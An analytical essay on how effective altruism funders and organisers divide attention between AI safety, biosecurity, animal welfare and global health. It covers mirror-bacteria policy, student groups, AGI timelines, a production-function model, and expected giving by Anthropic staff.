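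James Wagstaff, a structural biologist at Open Philanthropy, had visited Glass with Relman to discuss the danger. He left in 2024 to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which pays for research and discussion of the risk, and returned in January 2026, according to his staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *James Wagstaff*. The fund's backers include Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a long-established science funder. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, has also supported the fund. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* described a summit planned for Singapore in September 2026 as the best near-term opportunity to build agreement on a ban on mirror ribosomes, the parts that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins.

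Governments and scientific bodies have responded quickly. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and a Chinese arms control association jointly stated that nobody should ever create them, and the British government has promised to work on the risk.

Koehler predicted in 2023 that strange new problems would probably get less attention if money moved from EA to a few established fields. Mirror bacteria are a good example of such a problem, because biologists each knew part of it and nobody in any field was responsible for putting the parts together. But the case is better evidence for having a funder interested in worst cases than for having a large movement. A few grantmakers did most of the work on the general longtermist side, and a foundation could employ people like them without funding student groups.

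A larger audience became useful later. James Smith, who now leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, told 80,000 Hours that probably only about ten people were working full-time on the risks of mirror biology. A careers organisation with many thousands of readers can help a field that small by finding five more good people to work in it.

Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, says mirror organisms are far beyond present science and that mirror ribosomes could help produce medicines. Others point out that the immune system already recognises some sugars in both forms. The dispute is hard to settle by experiment because the most direct test would require making the organism. If the critics are right, restrictions could delay useful drugs for little benefit.

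### Respectability and secrecy

Biosecurity specialists have good reasons to accept EA funding but keep some distance from its community. Many of them advise governments, and someone advising on vaccine stockpiles does not want to answer questions about FTX. Zabel also noted that EA brings together people with conflicting needs. Someone who studies wild animal suffering may want to discuss freely whether insects have feelings, while someone working on policy in Washington may care more about looking respectable. Neither would have to give way if each field had its own community.

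A more unusual problem is that biosecurity researchers sometimes have to keep their best evidence secret, because a detailed explanation of how to make a virus spread more easily could help an attacker. EAs usually expect people to publish their reasoning and let strangers criticise it. A researcher who says that a danger is serious but that she can't explain why will sound evasive on the EA Forum, even if she is behaving responsibly.

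The scientists who studied mirror bacteria compromised between secrecy and openness. Their article in *Science* appeared almost three years after Esvelt's conversation with Relman, and in the months before publication they briefed the White House, the British and Singaporean governments, and the United Nations. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who wasn't involved, called their decision to make their conclusions public a model of responsible science. Openness was easier because mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away. Publishing would have been much riskier if one skilled person could have made them in a year.

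A general movement encourages thousands of people to think about how civilisation might end. Some of them may notice a danger that experts have missed, and one may post it online without first asking anyone whether that is wise. Organisers can lower this risk by teaching newcomers whom to consult privately, but this practice is easier to enforce in a small profession whose members know one another.

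The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, shows that an organisation can work with both a specific field and the general movement. Its biosecurity unit works closely with the British government, and the unit's head sits on a panel of scientific experts for the European Commission. In 2026 the unit gave a talk at EA Global in London about gaps in policy on AI and biology.

### Space at the conference

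Animal welfare and global health have much less trouble with secrets, but they compete with AI for attention. Zach Robinson published figures for the three main stages at the 2023 EA Global conferences. The last column of the table below converts his shares of cause-specific content into shares of all content.

| Content | Share of cause-specific content | Share of all main-stage content |
|---|---|---|
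| Existential risk | 64% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 21% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 15% | 10% |
| Questions that cut across causes | – | 33% |

At a conference with 30 main-stage talks, an animal advocate would find about three on her own cause and ten on general subjects. The conference might still be good value for her, because CEA got most of its money at that time from Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team. Funders worried about AI and pandemics were therefore paying for much of a conference that gave about a quarter of its main-stage talks to animals and global health. If AI safety moved all its events elsewhere, that money might well go with them.

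For many people at EA Global conferences, the talks matter less than the private meetings, which depend on who else comes. In 2023 someone who worked on global health asked the organisers of an EA Global in Boston whether it would be worth attending. The organisers estimated that about 10% of attendees would focus on global health. The applicant took this to mean 100 to 150 people and was satisfied, but would have hesitated at half that number. Others had already said at these conferences that they weren't sure they still belonged there, and if they stop coming, people who work on the same problems have less reason to attend.

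The selection can start much earlier, in student groups. *University EA Groups Need Fixing* is a 2023 essay by a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group. He described an introductory course that moved from effective charities and animals to the end of the world, longtermism and AI. In his account, the students who liked the later weeks stayed, while those who cared about the earlier subjects could easily conclude that EA had no place for them. He admitted that he was exaggerating and probably overestimated the influence of the people who led the discussions. In the last week of one course, his five students disagreed about the most pressing problem, with two naming AI safety, two global health and one climate change.

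A former organiser at another university replied that their EA group had felt like an AI safety club. The organiser had been quite certain that they could get CEA funding by claiming to put AI first, but was unwilling to lie. Neither account shows how common the problem was, but Jessica McCurdy, who then ran CEA's support for university groups, wrote that the student was not alone in these concerns.

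One reader of the essay also thought that only about 10% of Open Philanthropy's funding went to causes that weren't longtermist. Others corrected this, saying that such causes had always received more than half. The first reader then narrowed the complaint to funding for recruitment, events and other support. CEARCH's figures give this some backing, since longtermist work received about 65% of such funding from 2021 to 2023.

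Recruitment is worth more to a donor worried about AI than to one fighting malaria. The malaria donor can buy bed nets and pay people outside EA to hand them out, but the AI donor needs people who understand the problem well enough to decide what to do next. One reader warned that this difference can mislead a community about its own opinions. If funders recruit mainly for existential risk because recruitment works best there, the groups will fill up with people who prioritise existential risk, even if it is no more important than poverty.

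Recruiting for global health can also raise money by finding donors. A student group that costs $20,000 a year would cover its costs if it persuaded one student a year to give $4,000 annually for five years after graduating, provided the student would otherwise have given nothing to good charities. But a malaria donor could spend the $20,000 on nets immediately, whereas the students' donations would arrive several years later, so the group would need to raise considerably more than that to be a good use of the donor's money.

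Sharing a movement with AI safety can also bring these fields donors who made their money in AI. Some of the Anthropic employees who have pledged a tenth of their income may give to animal welfare or global health because they know people in EA who work on those causes. A charity that left EA would have a harder time meeting such donors.

A member of Founders Pledge's research team, commenting on Koehler's post, said that working alongside people with other priorities had encouraged its global health researchers to accept more risk and its climate researchers to compare their work with work on other dangers. The commenter also thought that an organisation devoted to one cause has little incentive to say the cause has become less important, because its fundraising depends on saying the opposite.

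Some EAs in animal welfare and global health still feel that longtermists have made their lives harder. Zabel reported complaints that work on existential risk had damaged their reputations and taken over places they valued, including EA Global. She thought that if the complaints were true, longtermists should try hard to cooperate, and that more separate brands might help. For example, an animal charity trying to stop supermarkets from selling eggs from caged hens is unlikely to benefit from a news story about AI billionaires.

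### When everyone uses the same services

Forums, conferences and job boards become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. If 120 people interested in global health attend a conference, they can form 7,140 pairs. If half of them move to another conference, each group of 60 can form only 1,770, so the total falls by about half. The lost pairs are those between the two groups, which may be the least valuable if the groups have little in common.

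Splitting also means paying twice for things like software, moderators and event staff. AI safety can probably afford its own, but a small cause such as wild animal welfare may not be able to, and would depend on whatever remained of the shared services. Zabel supported new courses, groups and events about existential risk, but was unsure about building a rival to something like the EA Forum, because one provider tends to dominate such services.

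Fields that rely on one dominant provider of career advice are vulnerable if its priorities change. When 80,000 Hours turned towards AGI in 2025, Håkon Harnes, who is active in EA in Norway, asked whether newcomers would lose a familiar route into EA. Many people had first come to EA through global health or animals and only later taken an interest in AI, which can seem abstract or speculative at first. He also worried that if AI progress levelled off, 80,000 Hours would lose trust it had built by advising on many causes.

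A student planning a career in biosecurity made a more practical complaint on the EA Forum. They had left a path towards clinical medicine after browsing 80,000 Hours' list of problems, and wished the organisation had given notice so that others could prepare to take over the work it was about to drop. Another reader preferred the blunt announcement, arguing that EA's institutions had favoured AI for years and that young people could now make better-informed decisions.

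Probably Good, which gives career advice across many causes, now fills part of the gap, as do Animal Advocacy Careers and CEA's services for people changing careers. In biosecurity, BlueDot's course and the newsletter's list of openings also help.

80,000 Hours is still involved in these causes. In July 2026 the biosecurity newsletter sent readers to the biosecurity section of the 80,000 Hours job board. It is harder to replace the single site where a medical student could arrive knowing nothing about biosecurity and leave with a new plan, because specialist services mostly help people who already know which speciality they want.

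### A separate movement for AI safety

MacAskill replied to the Columbia student in August 2023 and proposed that AI safety have its own movement, since he thought it had become large enough. Unlike global health or farm animal welfare, it still overlapped heavily with EA and the rationalists. He thought separate institutions for AI would give EA more room "to be its own thing", a community that asks how to do the most good and offers several answers.

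He also thought the overlap was distorting local groups. New AI safety researchers are easier for an organiser to count than people who have thought hard about the world's problems and reached their own conclusions. He feared that AI safety, on its current path, would "end up eating EA". He thought this would be a major loss, even though he wanted much more spending on AI safety, because EA would still be valuable if AI progress slowed, if AI safety stopped being neglected, or if the case for it turned out to be wrong.

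Later that year Tom Barnes suggested a similar but more detailed arrangement. AI safety would expand among AI researchers and engineers, while EA would expand in other causes and as a movement for its own principles. EA would then be about as close to AI safety as it already is to animal welfare. A reader compared EA to a university, which remains useful after its students graduate. Another reader had met someone at EA Global in 2023 who came only because a friend mentioned that it covered AI safety, so AI safety may have been missing people too because it lacked a clear identity.

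One critic of MacAskill's proposal had come to AI safety through EA principles and objected to pushing such people out. The critic was happy for others to build an AI safety movement, but thought it "obviously backwards" for EAs to protect EA by spending money and time on a different movement. EA had too little of both, the critic argued, and would be giving away one of its best successes, having taken AI risk seriously before most people did. Another reader feared that people with different priorities would stop meeting. A third suggested that AI safety might not need a movement, since most global health work is done without one, and that it might suffer less from groupthink as an ordinary profession.

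Much of the separation has happened since then, and MacAskill wrote in 2025 that EA had lost ground to AI safety groups on campuses, so the critic was partly right about people. The fear about money looks less justified so far, because CEA's spending stayed almost level in 2025 and its audience grew.

Animal welfare and global health may get less room than the 2023 proposal seemed to offer them. MacAskill later wanted a share for neglected problems connected with AGI that would fill at least three weeks of a ten-week course. If AI safety and pandemics kept two weeks between them and general principles took three, that would leave one week each for poverty and animals.

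## Timelines, delay and how to divide a budget

Even an excellent recruit who joins a campus group in December 2026 may start work too late to help. In October 2025, MacAskill supposed that a typical member of a university EA group is 20 and needs three years before contributing much to AI safety, so a student recruited then would start in 2028 at best. A 20-year-old who joins in December 2026 would start at the end of 2029.

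How much she achieves after that depends on when AGI arrives. The table compares her with a 40-year-old security engineer who needs only six months to learn about AI safety. It assumes, for simplicity, that human research stops mattering once AGI exists, though people may well have useful work to do afterwards.

| AGI arrives at the end of | Years of useful work from the student | Years of useful work from the engineer |
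|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2030 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2036 | 7 | 9.5 |

If both do equally good work each year, a funder who is sure AGI will arrive in 2030 should be willing to pay 3.5 times as much to recruit the engineer as to recruit the student. A funder who is sure of 2036 should be willing to pay 1.36 times as much, and one who thinks the two dates equally likely should be willing to pay about 1.6 times as much. The engineer will probably also do better work at first. And as MacAskill points out, the field most needs extra technical researchers if AGI comes soon, and in that case the student could contribute least.

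Forecasts differ enough to change the answer. 80,000 Hours now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, which would give the student up to six years. But Coefficient Giving reported in May 2026 that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expected AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If they are right, AI systems will be able to do the job before the student finishes training.

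An EA group can lengthen the delay, because its members usually spend time comparing causes before choosing one. If that takes an extra year, the student loses her only year of work before AGI if it arrives in 2030, but one of seven if it arrives in 2036. Short timelines therefore favour cause-first over EA-first recruitment, and experienced specialists over students recruited either way.

Funders also need years to find out whether a student group works. One reader of Jeyapragasan's 2023 argument for AI safety groups, *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB*, noted that most of a group's effect comes several years after students join. An organiser who tries a new approach today may not know until about 2030 whether it produced good researchers.

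### Problems that will outlast alignment

MacAskill still thinks students are worth funders' attention. He wants student groups to prepare more people for the problems besides alignment that AGI could bring, because work on many of them will stay useful for longer. Alignment researchers have to succeed before developers build AI systems that people can no longer correct. Those who start after that can do little, but governments may still have to decide what rights AI systems should have and who may claim resources in space.

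These problems also matter more in scenarios where students have time to work on them. If AGI comes late or develops slowly, MacAskill expects a lower risk of AI takeover, so other problems would make up a larger share of the risk. He adds that students are unusually open to strange ideas and have time to study them in depth. In 2025 he didn't think the argument was conclusive, but he expected it to get stronger over the next couple of years.

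MacAskill accepts that the argument is weaker if AGI is only three years away. Some people think funders should plan mainly for that case, because their actions would matter most in it. He doubts this, because people would be acting in chaos and with little knowledge, and because he expects the future to be worth less after such a rushed transition, even if humanity survives. A longer timeline also gives movements time to grow. A group that doubles every two years will be 32 times as large after ten years, but less than three times as large after three.

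MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that nobody builds better-than-human AI within ten years, even if investment grows as far as it can. He thinks progress would then slow, because spending could not keep rising at the same rate, and timelines would probably become much longer. In that case, the student could still have most of her career ahead of her, and a movement that had trained people only for an emergency in 2030 would look badly prepared. MacAskill treats his own focus on AGI as a plan for the next five years.

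### The boom and the next dollar

The best counterargument MacAskill had heard is that AI safety field-building is booming. Many students want to learn about AI, and a university with an EA group instead of an AI safety group may fail to reach them, as the applications at MIT suggest. He found this argument strong enough that his advice would depend on the details of the local group.

A boom makes recruits easier to find, but the next dollar may still do little good. Funders often judge a programme by its average results. Suppose an AI safety course has cost $200,000 and added 20 people to the field, or one for every $10,000. The course has already accepted its best applicants, so another $200,000 might add only four people, at $50,000 each. If EA groups would add six people with the same money, the funder should give it to the groups, even if they have cost $20,000 per person in the past.

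Public attention can also make a programme look more successful while it becomes less useful. Suppose that in 2021 an introductory series reached 1,000 students and 50 later worked on AI safety, 10 of whom would have done so anyway, so the series added 40 people. In 2026 the same series might reach 1,000 students and 100 might enter the field, but 80 of them would have entered anyway because AI is in the news every day. The series would then have added only 20 people, although the organisers could report twice as many entrants as in 2021.

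One reader of *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* guessed that AI safety groups mostly attracted students who were already interested in AI, and that EA groups, if anything, did more to interest people who weren't. If so, an EA group could get fewer applications and still bring more new people into AI safety. But an EA group may also spend much of its effort on people who never work on AI.

News coverage can persuade a student that AI is dangerous, but it can't replace the advanced training that teaches her how to test a model for hidden goals. Research fellowships already turn away nearly all their applicants, so a funder who wants to make use of the boom might do better to pay for mentors and jobs than for another introductory course. Another of Jeyapragasan's readers similarly argued in 2023 that new safety organisations and better resources for working engineers mattered more than persuading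 students one at a time.

### A formula for money, labour and culture

Movement builders can also help people already in a field use their time better. MacAskill wrote that EA organisations had concentrated on growth for a year or two, with good results, but had neglected the movement's culture, by which he meant the habits that help people notice and respond to changes in the world. He thought improving this culture was now worth more than further growth, partly because recruitment and fundraising usually take years, while people already involved can change their work sooner.

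He supported this with a production function, a formula economists use to relate what an economy produces to the resources it uses. The version in his footnote multiplies the terms for money and labour. The standard version adds them, and this is what he appears to have intended:

V = A[αM^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(υ/ρ)

*V* is the value the movement produces, *M* is its money and *L* is its labour. *A* stands for culture, institutions and knowledge, and multiplies whatever the money and labour produce. The other three symbols describe how the inputs combine:

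- α is the weight on money. MacAskill puts it below one half for work on existential risk, because such work depends more on people.
- ρ describes how easily money can replace labour. He puts it below zero, meaning that each is a poor substitute for the other.
- υ describes returns to scale. He puts it below one, because a movement takes its best opportunities first and gets less from later ones.

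Suppose, for illustration, that α = 0.4, ρ = −1 and υ = 0.8, and that all three inputs start at 1. Nobody has estimated the real values.

| Inputs | Value produced | Gain from raising *A* by 20% | Gain from raising labour by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Twice the money | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Twice the labour | 1.33 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Twice the money and labour | 1.74 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
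| Ten times the money | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Doubling both money and labour raises the gain from better culture from 0.20 to 0.35. This illustrates MacAskill's point that a movement about to become much larger has more to gain from using its resources well.

The last row is less favourable to his conclusion. If money grows tenfold while labour stays the same, the gain from extra labour more than doubles, but the gain from better culture rises by only 43%. With these numbers, even unlimited money could not raise the total above about 1.5, because there would be too few people to use it. A large increase in donations could therefore strengthen the case for recruiting specialists more than the case for improving culture.

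The formula also leaves out costs. Better culture gives a larger gain than more labour in every row, but a 20% improvement in culture might be far harder to achieve than a 20% increase in staff. *A* covers so much that a funder could hardly measure whether a grant had improved it. MacAskill warned that he isn't an economist and hoped someone would propose a better model, ideally one in which people can spend some of their time improving *A*.

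He also expects AI to change the relationship between money and labour. Once an AI system can fill a role, an organisation can buy as many copies as it can afford without hiring anyone. This would raise ρ in the formula. If ρ reached 0.5, ten times the money would produce an output of 2.71 instead of 1.43, and a shortage of people would matter much less. When the student starts at the end of 2029, money might already be able to buy much of the work she trained to do.

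### How much AI company staff may give

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 made a large increase in funding much more likely. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. At that price, the founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are worth $112 billion. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledges at $37.8 billion.

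The available estimates measure quite different things:

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges at the November share price | $112 billion in total | Shares that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away |
| Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, May 2026 | $37–100 billion a year | Giving that could follow from wealth created by AI companies, to all causes |
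| Traders on Manifold, a prediction market, May 2026 | Slightly over $3 billion in total by the end of 2030 (median) | Money that people and Anthropic actually donate from Anthropic shares |

The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026) reports the full range of Ransohoff's estimate, while Pollard reports only the lower figure and calls it napkin math. The estimate counts what people intend to give, which may be far more than they actually give.

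Traders in Manifold's *how much Anthropic money will have been donated to charity?* gave a 32% chance that the total would be below $1 billion and a 29% chance that it would be above $10 billion. The market was small, and Anthropic's later sale would probably raise the forecasts. The wide spread is still a useful reason not to treat pledges as money that charities will soon receive.

No good estimate separates ordinary employees from founders. Anthropic has about 5,300 staff, many of whom will become millionaires. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half take part in the company's donation-matching programme, and that early employees could have each dollar they gave matched with three more. But Pollard notes that many of them can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Transformer points out that nobody can force donors to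 keep promises like the Giving What We Can pledge. Rich people also often give little at first because they are busy.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the November price, into a public benefit fund. Independent AI safety groups may receive little of this money. Olson reports that Anthropic expects to continue much of its safety research in-house and suggested AI's effects on jobs as one use for the fund.

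AI safety could still receive far more money than it does now. A tenth of Ransohoff's lower figure would give the field another $3.7 billion a year. The 2026 forecasts in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, compared with roughly $550 million given in 2025. Many of these numbers are guesses, and the bulletin may count some grants twice, but spending seems to have more than tripled before most Anthropic employees could give away their shares.

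### Judgement, specialists or money

Coefficient Giving considers grantmakers scarcer than money. It says dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years. A new grantmaker on its AI team would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million.

Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on the EA Forum, doubted that grantmakers were so scarce. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker would follow fewer than three organisations. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low. She also thought the number of people already in the field was a poor guide, because grantmakers spend much of their time looking for people who could join it and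 start new organisations.

Abramovitch was not persuaded, and thought that if so much money was available, some grantmakers should perhaps leave to do the work themselves. Both sides think skilled people are scarcer than money, but they disagree about whether those people should choose projects or run them. On either view, the average new student is less valuable than someone who can already found or manage an organisation. A second Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that senior people were a much tighter bottleneck than juniors, partly because new staff need experienced managers.

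Some jobs, however, don't require a long apprenticeship. Coefficient Giving has hired several generalist grantmakers straight from university or around graduate school, and says that each directed large sums within 18 months. One reader noted that they had all attended Harvard or Oxford, so their success may be weak evidence of what most graduates could do. But a student ready to make grants by mid-2028 could work for two and a half years before the end of 2030, compared with one year for the researcher in MacAskill's example.

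Some kinds of money also remain scarce. *We need unhobbled donors*, a post from May 2026, calls for donors who will back early projects, take risks and openly support public campaigns. It argues that a dollar can buy things in 2026 that it can't in 2028, because political opportunities disappear and talented people choose other careers. Its example is the American midterm elections, which have already passed. This gives donors who have money now a reason to fund people and organisations that can make good use of the larger donations later.

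The new donors will also have to choose between causes, which general EA groups teach people to do. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice the total from four of its largest rivals, according to Transformer. If conversations at such a conference led one donor to move $100 million to work that does twice as much good, the benefit would equal that of giving another $100 million to the original work. An event like this can produce results within months, while an introductory course for undergraduates takes years.

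The benefit depends on donors reaching different conclusions or finding projects that others have missed. Transformer warns that Anthropic employees already share a worldview with many of the groups that assess AI companies, and may mainly fund people who agree with them. Another conference where everyone recommends the same ten organisations would add little new judgement about what to fund. Some of those organisations also won't accept the money. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives to protect its independence.

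### What people recommend

None of the main recommendations gives a budget in dollars, and each responds to a different starting point.

| Who | Recommendation | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Zabel, 2022–23 | Try a medium-sized shift away from EA-first recruitment for a few years | Most organisers opened with EA or longtermism |
| Jeyapragasan, 2023 | Give AI safety groups a larger share of additional resources, and keep EA groups | ChatGPT had raised interest in AI and FTX had damaged EA's reputation |
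| CEA, since 2024 | Promote EA principles across several causes, with AI safety receiving the most attention | Other organisations were building AI safety as a separate field |
| MacAskill, 2025 | Where possible, have both groups at a university, with many shared events on preparing for AGI | AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups |

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Suppose, using invented figures, that EA-first work received 80% of recruitment money in 2022 and that the best share was 50%. Zabel would have been right to recommend shifting money away from it. If its share had fallen to 20% by 2025, MacAskill would have been right to recommend shifting some money back. A funder who asks which of them was right could easily move money in the wrong direction.

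The clearest sign that the shift went too far is that Zabel, who had recommended it, agreed with MacAskill in October 2025 that it had, though she was speaking only for herself. MacAskill thought FTX's collapse and the surge of interest in AI had contributed to the shift.

MacAskill had written that most of EA's leading thinkers seemed to have abandoned it. Zabel thought most of them still held EA's values and were working hard towards its goals, but no longer believed this required paying much attention to EA itself. MacAskill strongly agreed, and thought it would be a shame if people mistook their focus on practical work for a loss of commitment.

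Neither of them estimated how far the shift should be reversed, and two people's agreement can't show that the next dollar would do more good in EA than in AI safety. CEA's audience was already growing again in 2025, so some of the correction may have happened without extra money.

Zabel's clarification suggests a way to strengthen EA with fairly little effort. If experienced people still share its aims, organisers only need to make it easier for newcomers to learn from them, not win them back. MacAskill wanted such people to write on the EA Forum, mention EA in interviews and attend more conferences. If 100 of them spent five days a year on this, that would total about two years of full-time work. But that time is valuable when senior specialists are the main shortage. Michelle Hutchinson, who replied to his essay, finds the Forum and conferences tiring and would rather see organisations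 create jobs for this purpose than ask specialists to leave their own work.

Universities with enough organisers can follow MacAskill's advice by keeping both groups and sharing speakers. If only one student is willing to organise, her own abilities matter more. In 2023, one of Jeyapragasan's readers suggested that EA funders invest in AI safety communities for a couple of years and then check whether they had gained lasting members and done useful work. A funder who expects AGI in 2036 has time to wait for the results, but for one who expects it in 2030, the test would use up half the time left.
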